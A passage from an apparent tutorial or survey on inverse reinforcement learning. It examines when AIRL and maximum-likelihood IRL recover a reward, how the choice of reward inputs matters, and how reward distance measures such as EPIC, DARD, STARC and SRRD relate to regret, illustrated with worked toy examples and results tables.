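3. Adjust the policy to maximise log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s,a,s') − log π(a|s).

The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so in the third step the learner solves the soft-optimal problem with f as its reward and λ = 1.

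For example, suppose the expert is the soft-optimal courier, who takes the short road with probability 0.73, and the learner starts by taking each road half the time. The learner's reward is the log of the best discriminator's odds, which is log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 for the short road and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62 for the long one, so the learner shifts towards the short road. Once it takes the short road with probability 0.73, both rewards are zero and training stops.

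In general, when the learner behaves exactly like the expert, no classifier can do better than guessing, and the best D is 1/2 everywhere. This means exp(f) = π(a|s), and since the learner's policy is now the expert's policy π_E,

f(s,a,s') = log π_E(a|s).

For a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1, this is the soft advantage Q^λ(s,a) − V^λ(s).

GAIL, an earlier imitation method, uses a discriminator without this built-in form. Its output also ends up at 1/2 everywhere, which leaves nothing that could serve as a reward. AIRL avoids this because its formula contains π(a|s), so f must equal log π(a|s) for the output to be 1/2. But Kang points out that this score contains no new information, since an observer could estimate log π_E(a|s) by counting the expert's actions. The hard part is separating the score into immediate reward and future value.

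### Splitting the score

Fu and colleagues write the score as

f = g + γh(s') − h(s).

The term g is meant to represent the reward, and the potential h is meant to absorb any shaping. In a deterministic environment with a state-only reward, the true reward and the soft value function fit as g and h, because log π_E(a|s) = r(s) + γV^λ(s') − V^λ(s). Whether other choices of g and h also fit depends on the inputs of g.

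Suppose button a turns a lamp on and button b turns it off, whatever the lamp's current state. The expert gets 1 point for each step that starts with the lamp on, and γ = 0.9. The "on" state is therefore worth exactly 1 more than "off", so the expert presses a with probability 0.71. The score has to be log 0.71 = −0.34 for a and log 0.29 = −1.24 for b.

If g sees only the state, the score has to satisfy two equations for each state s:

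g(s) + 0.9h(on) − h(s) = −0.34,

g(s) + 0.9h(off) − h(s) = −1.24.

Subtracting the second from the first gives h(on) − h(off) = 1. The first equation has the same right-hand side for both states, so g(on) − g(off) = h(on) − h(off) = 1, and AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant.

If g also takes the action as an input, every function h fits, because g(s,a) can compensate for any choice of h. With h = 0, g is −0.34 for a and −1.24 for b. Like the shaped state-action rewards in the previous section, this g fails if the buttons swap effects, because an agent that maximises it still presses a with probability 0.71.

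### What recovery requires

Kang proves that AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant under four conditions:

1. The true reward and g both depend on the state only.
2. The dynamics are deterministic.
3. All states are linked, and every state can both follow and precede some state.
4. Training reaches the exact optimum, where f = log π_E(a|s) on every possible transition.

To prove this, let Δ = h − V^λ and δ = g − r. Both the learned pair and the true pair produce the same score, so subtracting one from the other gives

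δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s') = 0

for every possible transition. Any two states that can follow s must therefore have the same Δ. The links extend this to all states, so Δ is a constant c, and δ is the constant (1 − γ)c.

The lamp example, where g depends on state and action, shows what happens when the first condition fails. The third condition fails for the robot that had to change square colour at every step, because Δ can take one value on white squares and another on black ones. It also fails when the agent never re-enters a starting state, because only the difference g − h for that state appears in the equations.

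The fourth condition is partly practical. Kang notes that adversarial training can fail to converge or can converge to the wrong solution, in which case f reflects where training ended up rather than the expert. Fu and colleagues mention a related problem, that a learned reward tends to explain behaviour only near the learner's current policy, which makes it hard to train a new agent on it from scratch. They reduced this problem by also training the discriminator on transitions from the learner's previous 20 iterations.

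### Why random next states break the match

The version of Sam who cares only about health gets 7 points for a healthy weekend and 0 for a sick one. If Sam is healthy now and stays healthy, the score with a state-only g is g(healthy) + γh(healthy) − h(healthy), which is the same whether Sam relaxed or partied. At the optimum, the score would have to equal the logarithm of the action's probability, which is −0.10 for relaxing and −2.31 for partying. No g and h can satisfy both, so the fourth condition cannot hold.

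Fu and colleagues suggest viewing f in such environments as an estimate of the advantage from a single sample. If g is Sam's true reward and h the true soft value function, f is 0.34 when Sam stays healthy and −8.51 when Sam falls sick. After relaxing, these values average to 0.95 × 0.34 − 0.05 × 8.51 = −0.10, which is the advantage of relaxing. But D is not linear in f, so D can be wrong even when f is right on average. With a learner that behaves exactly like Sam, D should be 0.5 for every transition, but it is 0.61 if Sam relaxes and stays healthy, and about 0.0002 if Sam relaxes and falls sick. The discriminator wrongly classifies the unlucky transition as almost certainly the learner's, so further training would move g and h away from their true values.

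Giving g access to the action makes an exact match possible but leads to the wrong reward. The score must not vary with the next state, so h must be the same at every state that can follow a given state-action pair. Every transition is possible in Sam's environment, so h is constant and g equals log π_E(a|s) plus a constant. This is the short-sighted reward that led to the wrong prediction that Sam would keep relaxing when sick after the medicine arrived.

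Giving g the next state as an input as well does not help, because the whole score must still equal log π_E(a|s). The courier's short road therefore gets −0.31 whether it ends in a delivery or a puncture. Of all the redistributions over successor states, AIRL's optimum is the one that gives every possible successor the same score. Impossible transitions never appear in the training data, so their scores depend on how the algorithm is initialised and how it generalises.

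Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024), whose method Kang discusses, replace h(s') with its average under a learned model of the dynamics:

f(s,a) = g + γE[h(s') | s,a] − h(s).

The true reward and value function now fit exactly, apart from errors in the learned model. For the health-minded Sam, they give −0.10 for relaxing and −2.31 for partying when healthy. With a state-only g, whether they are the only functions that fit depends on whether the environment meets the kernel criterion from the section on identifying state-only rewards. Sam's environment meets it, but the three-state environment does not. With a state-action g, every h fits again, as it did for the lamp.

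### AIRL's experiments

The recovery proof does not cover the environments of Fu and colleagues in which actions had random outcomes. The state-only version still succeeded there, so the method can work where the proof does not apply. The state-action version instead recovered a shaped advantage function, which is consistent with the argument about Sam, where random next states push g towards log π_E.

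In the maze with the moved wall, rewards with state-action inputs encouraged the agent to follow its old route, which was now blocked. The state-only reward led the damaged four-legged robot to a new gait, in which it turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs.

Using a state-only reward did not make up for GAN-GCL's poor fit to the expert. GAN-GCL, a predecessor of AIRL that classifies whole trajectories instead of single transitions, scored −43.4 on the damaged robot with a state-only reward and −44.8 with a state-action reward, far below AIRL's 130.3. Fu and colleagues found that GAN-GCL performed poorly even on the original task.

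AIRL has had mixed results in later comparisons. Venuto, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *oIRL*, used it as a baseline on two altered versions of the four-legged robot. On a robot with one shortened leg, AIRL scored 134.3, compared with 335.4 for training on the true reward. On a robot with legs twice as long, it scored −11.6, compared with 142.9. However, they transferred the trained policy without retraining it on the learned reward, so these results provide little evidence about whether the reward itself transfers.

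### Maximum likelihood with state-only rewards

A more direct approach is to search for the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) does this with an algorithm called ML-IRL, which searches for the reward whose soft-optimal policy maximises the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions.

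Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, the journal version of the paper, rewrite this log-likelihood as

E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] − E[V^λ(s₀)],

where the first average is over the expert's runs and the second is over starting states. The first term rewards the candidate for giving the expert a high return. The second penalises it for giving the best possible policy a high return. With a state-only reward, the first term requires only the states that the expert visited, so the method works even if nobody recorded the expert's actions.

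If each state has its own reward, a gradient step raises the reward of states that the expert visits more often than the current policy does, with later visits discounted, and lowers the reward of states that the expert visits less often. Zeng and colleagues alternate one step of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward, which avoids solving the whole planning problem for every candidate reward. They prove that this gets close to a point where the gradient is zero. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such a point maximises the likelihood.

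Random next states cause no mismatch here, because the policy comes from soft Q-values that already average over them. The reward is still ambiguous, because expected shaping leaves the policy, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. A state-action version can return any reward in the class, so Zeng and colleagues recommend state-action rewards for imitating the expert and state-only rewards for transfer.

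The next table shows how each form performed at imitation when the dynamics did not change. AIRL had 50 expert demonstrations and ML-IRL had one. The expert scores differ between the two sets of experiments, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Simulated robot | State-only | State-action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | Pendulum | −221.5 | −204.7 | −179.6 |
| AIRL | Swimmer | 136.4 | 139.1 | 141.1 |
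| AIRL | Ant | 1089.3 | 1238.6 | 1537.9 |
| AIRL | Half-Cheetah | 891.9 | 1839.8 | 1811.2 |
| ML-IRL | Hopper | 3089.8 | 3121.7 | 3592.6 |
| ML-IRL | Walker | 4380.2 | 4504.9 | 5344.2 |
| ML-IRL | Ant | 4675.3 | 4984.3 | 5926.2 |
| ML-IRL | Half-Cheetah | 4472.9 | 4086.9 | 5098.3 |
| ML-IRL | Humanoid | 5390.3 | 5240.6 | 5351.1 |

With AIRL, the state-only form did worse on all four robots and scored less than half as much on Half-Cheetah. With ML-IRL, the two forms scored within 10 per cent of each other, and the state-only form did better on Half-Cheetah. The state-only form alone is therefore unlikely to explain why AIRL scored so much lower with it on Half-Cheetah.

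Zeng and colleagues left AIRL out of their imitation results because it performed poorly even after extensive tuning, but they included it in two transfer tests with the damaged four-legged robot. In the first, each method learned a reward on the intact robot, and a new agent then used that reward to train on the damaged robot. In the second, each method trained on the damaged robot from the start, using demonstrations from the intact one.

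| Method | Reward from the intact robot | Demonstrations from the intact robot |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −1.04 | −11.78 |
| AIRL | 130.3 | −5.39 |
| f-IRL | 156.45 | 188.85 |
| ML-IRL, state-only | 187.69 | 221.51 |
| Training on the true reward | 320.15 | 320.15 |

The AIRL score of 130.3 matches the original paper's to the decimal, so it was probably copied rather than independently replicated. ML-IRL did best among the learned rewards but reached only 59 per cent of the score for the true reward.

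IQ-Learn, the weakest method in the table, learns a soft Q-function and computes a state-action reward from it. Kang shows that expected shaping does not change the part of IQ-Learn's objective that fits the expert. Only an added penalty on large rewards determines which of the equally well-fitting rewards it learns, and the true reward need not have the smallest penalty.

### Fixing the reward of one action

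The anchor-action assumption, introduced in the section on shaping, keeps the state-action form and relies on outside knowledge of one action's reward in each state. In an application by the economist John Rust, a manager decides when to replace bus engines. Replacing the engine is the anchor action, and its cost is part of the model.

Kang's proof rests on that section's equation for the soft value function. For λ = 1, it is the value equation of an agent that always takes the anchor action a₀ and receives an extra reward of −log π(a₀|s). The equation averages over next states, so the method works when next states are random, and it does not require linked states. Kang adds that, for deterministic dynamics, an anchor would also let AIRL recover a state-action reward, since AIRL's score already supplies the log-probabilities.

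Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation because it does not restrict which behaviour the model can explain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that the assumption is "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor can fit behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions about a new environment. Both descriptions are accurate, as Sam's original reward shows. Relaxing is worth 7 when Sam is healthy and 0 when sick, but an observer might take relaxing as the anchor and set its reward to zero in both states.

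| | Correct anchor (7 and 0) | Zero anchor (0 and 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for partying minus relaxing, healthy | 3 | 0.81 |
| Reward for partying minus relaxing, sick | 2 | −1.50 |
| Probability of partying when sick, original environment | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Probability of partying when sick, with the medicine | 0.88 | 0.18 |

The zero anchor reproduces Sam's behaviour exactly but wrongly implies that Sam dislikes parties when sick. The error arises because the anchor's true reward varies between states. If relaxing were worth 7 in both states, setting it to zero would only lower every reward by 7, which is harmless without terminal states.

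### When the agent cares about actions

A state-only model has the opposite weakness, because it can explain a preference between actions only by where the actions lead. Suppose an observer uses maximum likelihood to fit a state-only reward to the same Sam, who starts out healthy. At the optimum, the model has to match how often Sam is healthy, with later weekends discounted, but it need not match his actions.

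| | Sam | Fitted state-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted share of healthy weekends | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Probability of partying when healthy | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Probability of partying when sick | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Reward for being healthy minus being sick | 8 when partying, 7 when relaxing | 0.3 |

Sam's choices in the two states are again evidence for opposite preferences about health. Here they nearly cancel, so the inferred reward gives health almost no weight. With the medicine, both actions have the same effect when Sam is sick, so every state-only reward predicts that Sam would party with probability 0.5, while the actual probability is 0.88.

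The observer can detect this error without changing the environment by comparing the fitted action probabilities with the expert's in each state. This is a more useful check on a state-only model than an overall performance score, because a model can match the states that an expert visits and still misjudge the actions.

### Choosing the inputs

| Inputs | Can the reward fit every soft-optimal policy? | What full recovery requires | Typical error |
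|---|---|---|---|
| State | No | An agent that cares only about states, and dynamics that meet the kernel criterion | Mistaking a taste for an action for a taste for its consequences |
| State and action | Yes | A known reward for one action per state, or behaviour in several suitable environments | Mistaking concern for the future for an immediate preference |
| State, action and next state | Yes | Behaviour under enough different dynamics, or evidence about individual outcomes | Giving outcomes arbitrary rewards with the right average |

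State-action inputs are the safest choice for imitation in an unchanged environment, because they can represent any soft-optimal policy and the ambiguity does no harm there. For transfer, state-only inputs suit tasks such as reaching a place or moving forwards, where it matters little how the agent does it. They are a poor choice when the expert avoids effort or follows rules about how to act, unless the state records the effort or the rule violations.

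A reward that depends on the outcome of an action needs the next state as an input, but adding that input to the model does not provide evidence about which reward is correct. The courier's behaviour on one set of tyres fits state, state-action and transition rewards, so checking the action probabilities reveals no problem, even with the state-only reward that makes punctures the goal. Choosing the right inputs then requires other information, such as how the courier reacts to an actual puncture.

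## Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Someone who tests an IRL method on a known reward needs to judge how close the learned reward is to the true one. Comparing the numbers directly does not work, because adding 100 to all of Sam's rewards changes every number without affecting any decision. Researchers usually train an agent on the learned reward instead and watch what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this tests the reward in only one environment, and the same reward may fail in another.

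Several measures instead compute a distance directly from the two reward functions, using the same recipe:

1. Replace each reward with a standard representative of its class, so that equivalent rewards become identical.
2. Divide the representative by its size, so that multiplying a reward by a positive number makes no difference.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

The result is a pseudometric, which behaves like an ordinary distance except that it can be zero for two different reward functions. The choice of representative determines which differences between rewards affect it.

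### EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues call their measure EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It needs a distribution over states and another over actions. With S and S' drawn independently from the first and A from the second, the representative is

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')].

To see why this removes potential shaping, let m(s) be the average of R(s,A,S'). Shaping adds γk − Φ(s) to m(s), where k is the average potential. The three correction terms therefore change by

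γ(γk − Φ(s')) − (γk − Φ(s)) − γ(γk − k) = Φ(s) − γΦ(s'),

which cancels the shaping in R(s,a,s').

EPIC's last step computes the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two representatives over transitions from a chosen coverage distribution. The distance is 0 when ρ = 1 and 1 when ρ = −1. Positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, so this step also normalises the rewards.

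The formula for the representative does not contain the dynamics, so it includes rewards for impossible transitions. Gleave and colleagues want this, because those transitions may become possible in another environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) objects that a learned reward can be inaccurate on transitions outside its training data. Its alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws S' from P(·|s,A) and S'' from P(·|s',A):

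C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')].

DARD then computes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does. Both formulas keep the individual reward R(s,a,s') and are designed to remove only shaping, so a redistribution over successor states still changes the representative.

This matters a lot for the courier's rewards (10, −20) and (0, 20), which lead to the same behaviour but have an EPIC distance close to the maximum. Suppose that γ = 0.9, that both actions are available in all three states, and that every reward is zero except those for the two short-road outcomes and the 3 for a long-road delivery. If all the distributions are uniform, including the coverage distribution over the 18 transitions, the correlation between the EPIC representatives is −0.91 and the distance is 0.98. The distance is also 0.98 if the coverage distribution draws a state and action uniformly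 and the next state from the dynamics. With uniform coverage, the DARD distance is 0.94.

### STARC

*STARC* (short for Standardised Reward Comparison) defines a family of measures whose representatives are identical exactly when two rewards differ only by shaping and redistribution. One such representative, called Value-Adjusted Levelling or VAL, uses any fixed policy π:

c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')],

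where S' follows the dynamics. The right-hand side is the advantage of action a under π, which neither shaping nor redistribution changes. The policy doesn't have to be a good one.

On the 100-square grid, VAL's representatives have 300 dimensions, only as many as can be determined from a soft-optimal policy. EPIC's have 39,900 because EPIC removes only shaping.

For the courier, let π choose each road half the time. The depot is then worth 3.5, so the representative is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 for the short road, −0.5 for the long road and zero in the terminal states. Both rewards have this representative, so their STARC distance is 0.

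This result holds only for the old tyres. In the next table, STARC uses the same policy, divides each representative by the square root of its sum of squares, and takes half the straight-line distance between the results, so the distance runs from 0 to 1, as EPIC's does.

| Puncture risk | Short minus long road, (10, −20) | Short minus long road, (0, 20) | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
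| 5% | 5.5 | −2 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 40% | −5 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1 |

If the courier will keep the old tyres, the difference that EPIC detects is harmless and STARC gives the more useful answer. If the tyres may change, a STARC distance computed for the old ones doesn't show that the two rewards will make different roads optimal with the new ones. *STARC* suggests using the dynamics of the environment in which the reward will be evaluated, which works if those dynamics are known or can be sampled. With several candidate environments, one can compute a distance for each and look at the largest. EPIC is more suitable when the future dynamics are unknown, provided that the rewards for currently impossible transitions are meaningful.

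### Bounds on regret

A distance is useful if it limits how much an agent can lose by following the wrong reward. Let J₁ and J₂ be the average returns of a policy under R₁ and R₂. *STARC* proves that each of its measures d has a constant U such that, whenever R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂).

The left-hand side is the regret, the return lost under R₁ by using π₂ instead of π₁. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so the bound limits the regret as a fraction of that gap.

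The central step of the proof is short. Suppose that the returns of every policy under the two standardised rewards differ by at most ε. Then

J₁(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₂) − ε ≥ J₂(π₁) − ε ≥ J₁(π₁) − 2ε,

so the regret is at most 2ε. If no entry of the two standardised rewards differs by more than δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ).

The distance also gives a lower bound on regret. There is a constant L > 0 such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies has regret of at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂). The proof represents each policy by how often it makes each transition, with later visits discounted. Each reward then corresponds to a direction in the space of these visit counts, and a policy's return increases along that direction. If the directions for R₁ and R₂ differ, there are two policies with equal returns under R₂ but different returns under R₁, and a larger angle between the directions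 allows a larger regret.

A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and a distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies identically. The constants U and L depend on the environment and the chosen measure but not on the rewards. The theorems do not show that U and L are close, so a distance of 0.1 does not by itself mean that the agent loses 10 per cent of the available return.

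Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound for EPIC that also applies to new dynamics. If R_A and R_B are the rewards, the regret from using an optimal policy for R_B instead of one for R_A is at most

16K‖R_A‖ × D_EPIC(R_A,R_B)/(1 − γ).

Here ‖R_A‖ is the size of the reward function, and K is large if the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the optimal policies make often. For the courier's two rewards, the bound is more than 10,000 points, although choosing the wrong road on the old tyres loses the courier only 1 point.

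### Objections to EPIC and DARD

*STARC* objects that EPIC's bound depends on the size of the reward function, which can be far larger than any difference the agent's choices make. Suppose that one reward gives 104 for a short-road delivery and −396 for a puncture, that another gives 102 and −398, and that both give 3 for the long road. With the same uniform distributions as before, the EPIC distance is only 0.003. But on the old tyres the short road averages 4 under the first reward and 2 under the second, so the short road is better under the first and the long road is better under the second, and the STARC distance is 1.

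EPIC can also give a large distance between two rewards that rank policies the same way under any dynamics. In an example from *STARC*, the first reward is 1 if action a in state 1 leads back to state 1, and a small positive number if it leads to state 2. The second reward swaps these values, and both rewards are zero for all other transitions. For both rewards, under any dynamics that allow either outcome, the agent should take a in state 1 as often as possible, with earlier occasions counting for more. With two states, two actions, a small value of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the EPIC distance under uniform distributions is 0.70.

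Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, and argue that no distance can give one for arbitrary environments. Their example is an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does, where they say every policy has the same return. That is true of state-only rewards but not of rewards that depend on the action. Their conclusion still holds, because state-only rewards are enough to prove it. *STARC* can prove a lower bound because it fixes the dynamics.

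The objections to DARD concern its last correction term, which depends on both s and s' in a way that potential shaping cannot. Applying the formula can therefore do more than shape the reward, and applying it twice can give a different result from applying it once. *STARC* notes that nobody had proved a regret bound for DARD, and that impossible transitions can still affect it. Suppose three states follow one another in a fixed cycle, whatever the agent does. Two rewards are zero on every possible transition, but on impossible transitions one is positive for the first action and the other is positive for the second. Every policy has zero return under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between them is positive.

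### How well the distances track regret

*STARC* tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. Each pair was a random transition reward and a version of it moved part of the way towards another random reward. Each measure's score was the correlation between its distance and the regret from swapping the two rewards' optimal policies. In the table, L1 means normalisation and distance both use sums of absolute values, and L2 means both use the square root of a sum of squares.

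| Representative | Correlation with regret, L2 | Correlation with regret, L1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 |

VAL did best in both columns, but the measure with the highest correlation, 0.876, used a version of VAL that removes shaping and not redistribution. It weighted each transition by its probability when computing the distance. *STARC* suggests that this weighting has a similar effect to removing redistribution, because it ignores impossible transitions and gives unlikely ones little influence. With some other norms, that version of VAL did much worse. Normalisation mattered more than the choice of representative. Without normalisation, VAL's correlation was at most 0.171.

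The experiment measured regret under the same dynamics that VAL used, which favours STARC. It therefore does not test which measure best predicts regret after the dynamics change.

In larger environments, the distances have to be estimated from samples. *STARC* tried this on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that moves its fingertip to a target, with distances that range from 0 to 2. A shaped version of the true reward should be at distance 0 from the original, but the estimate was 0.90. The negative of the true reward should be at distance 2, but the estimate was 1.71. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target and 1.38 for a random reward. The estimates ranked the rewards in the expected order, but their values were unreliable.

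### Comparing rewards from sparse data

The available data often contain rewards for only a small fraction of transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show how this affects EPIC. They applied random shaping to a constant reward in an environment with eight states and one action, so the representative of any transition should be zero. Over 1,000 trials, the standard deviation of the estimated representative was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77 per cent missing.

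Their own measure, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), uses the representative

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S₁) − R(s,A,S₂) − γR(S₃,A,S₄) + γ²R(S₁,A,S₅) − γR(S₂,A,S₆) + γR(S₃,A,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,A,S₅)].

S₁ contains the states that follow s', and S₂ contains the non-terminal states that follow s. S₃ contains all the starting states of transitions in the data, and S₄, S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow S₃, S₁ and S₂, respectively. The last four terms cancel the potentials left by the earlier terms. Most terms need only transitions that follow the dynamics, and these transitions are more likely to appear in the data.

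Nyanhongo and colleagues also prove bounds on the error from leftover shaping, relative to the size of the rewards. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the bounds are M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. This is weak evidence for SRRD, because its bound is smallest as a result of its longer formula. For all three measures, the proof bounds the leftover shaping by 2M in the worst case, then divides by Z times the number of terms that remain in the formula, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD.

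On 20-by-20 grids, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of it, so the correct distance was 0. They sampled transitions separately for the two rewards. Over 200 trials at each level of sampling, SRRD approached 0 with less data than EPIC or DARD. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did barely better than comparing the raw rewards.

They also tested whether the distances could identify which agent a reward came from, by matching each reward to its nearest labelled neighbours. The test covered seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four sources of rewards in each. Averaged over the 28 combinations, accuracy was 67.3 per cent for raw rewards, 69.9 for EPIC, 70.0 for DARD and 73.6 for SRRD. SRRD significantly outperformed EPIC in 22 combinations and DARD in 24.

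An SRRD distance can still be far from the correct value. In another test on a 15-by-15 grid, two shaped versions of the same reward had an SRRD distance of about 0.58 even with data on every feasible transition. EPIC and DARD gave distances between 0.63 and 0.70.

SRRD does not remove redistribution. When the data is complete and all the sets of states have the same distribution, its last four terms cancel and it becomes identical to EPIC, so the courier's two rewards are again 0.98 apart. Nyanhongo and colleagues did not compare SRRD with STARC, because VAL requires a value function and they wanted to avoid repeated passes of computation. VAL only has to evaluate one fixed policy, not find the best one, but in a large environment this still means training a neural network.

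Sparse data also make redistribution harder to remove. VAL needs the average reward over each action's possible next states, but a data set with only one journey on the short road contains either the delivery or the puncture, not both.
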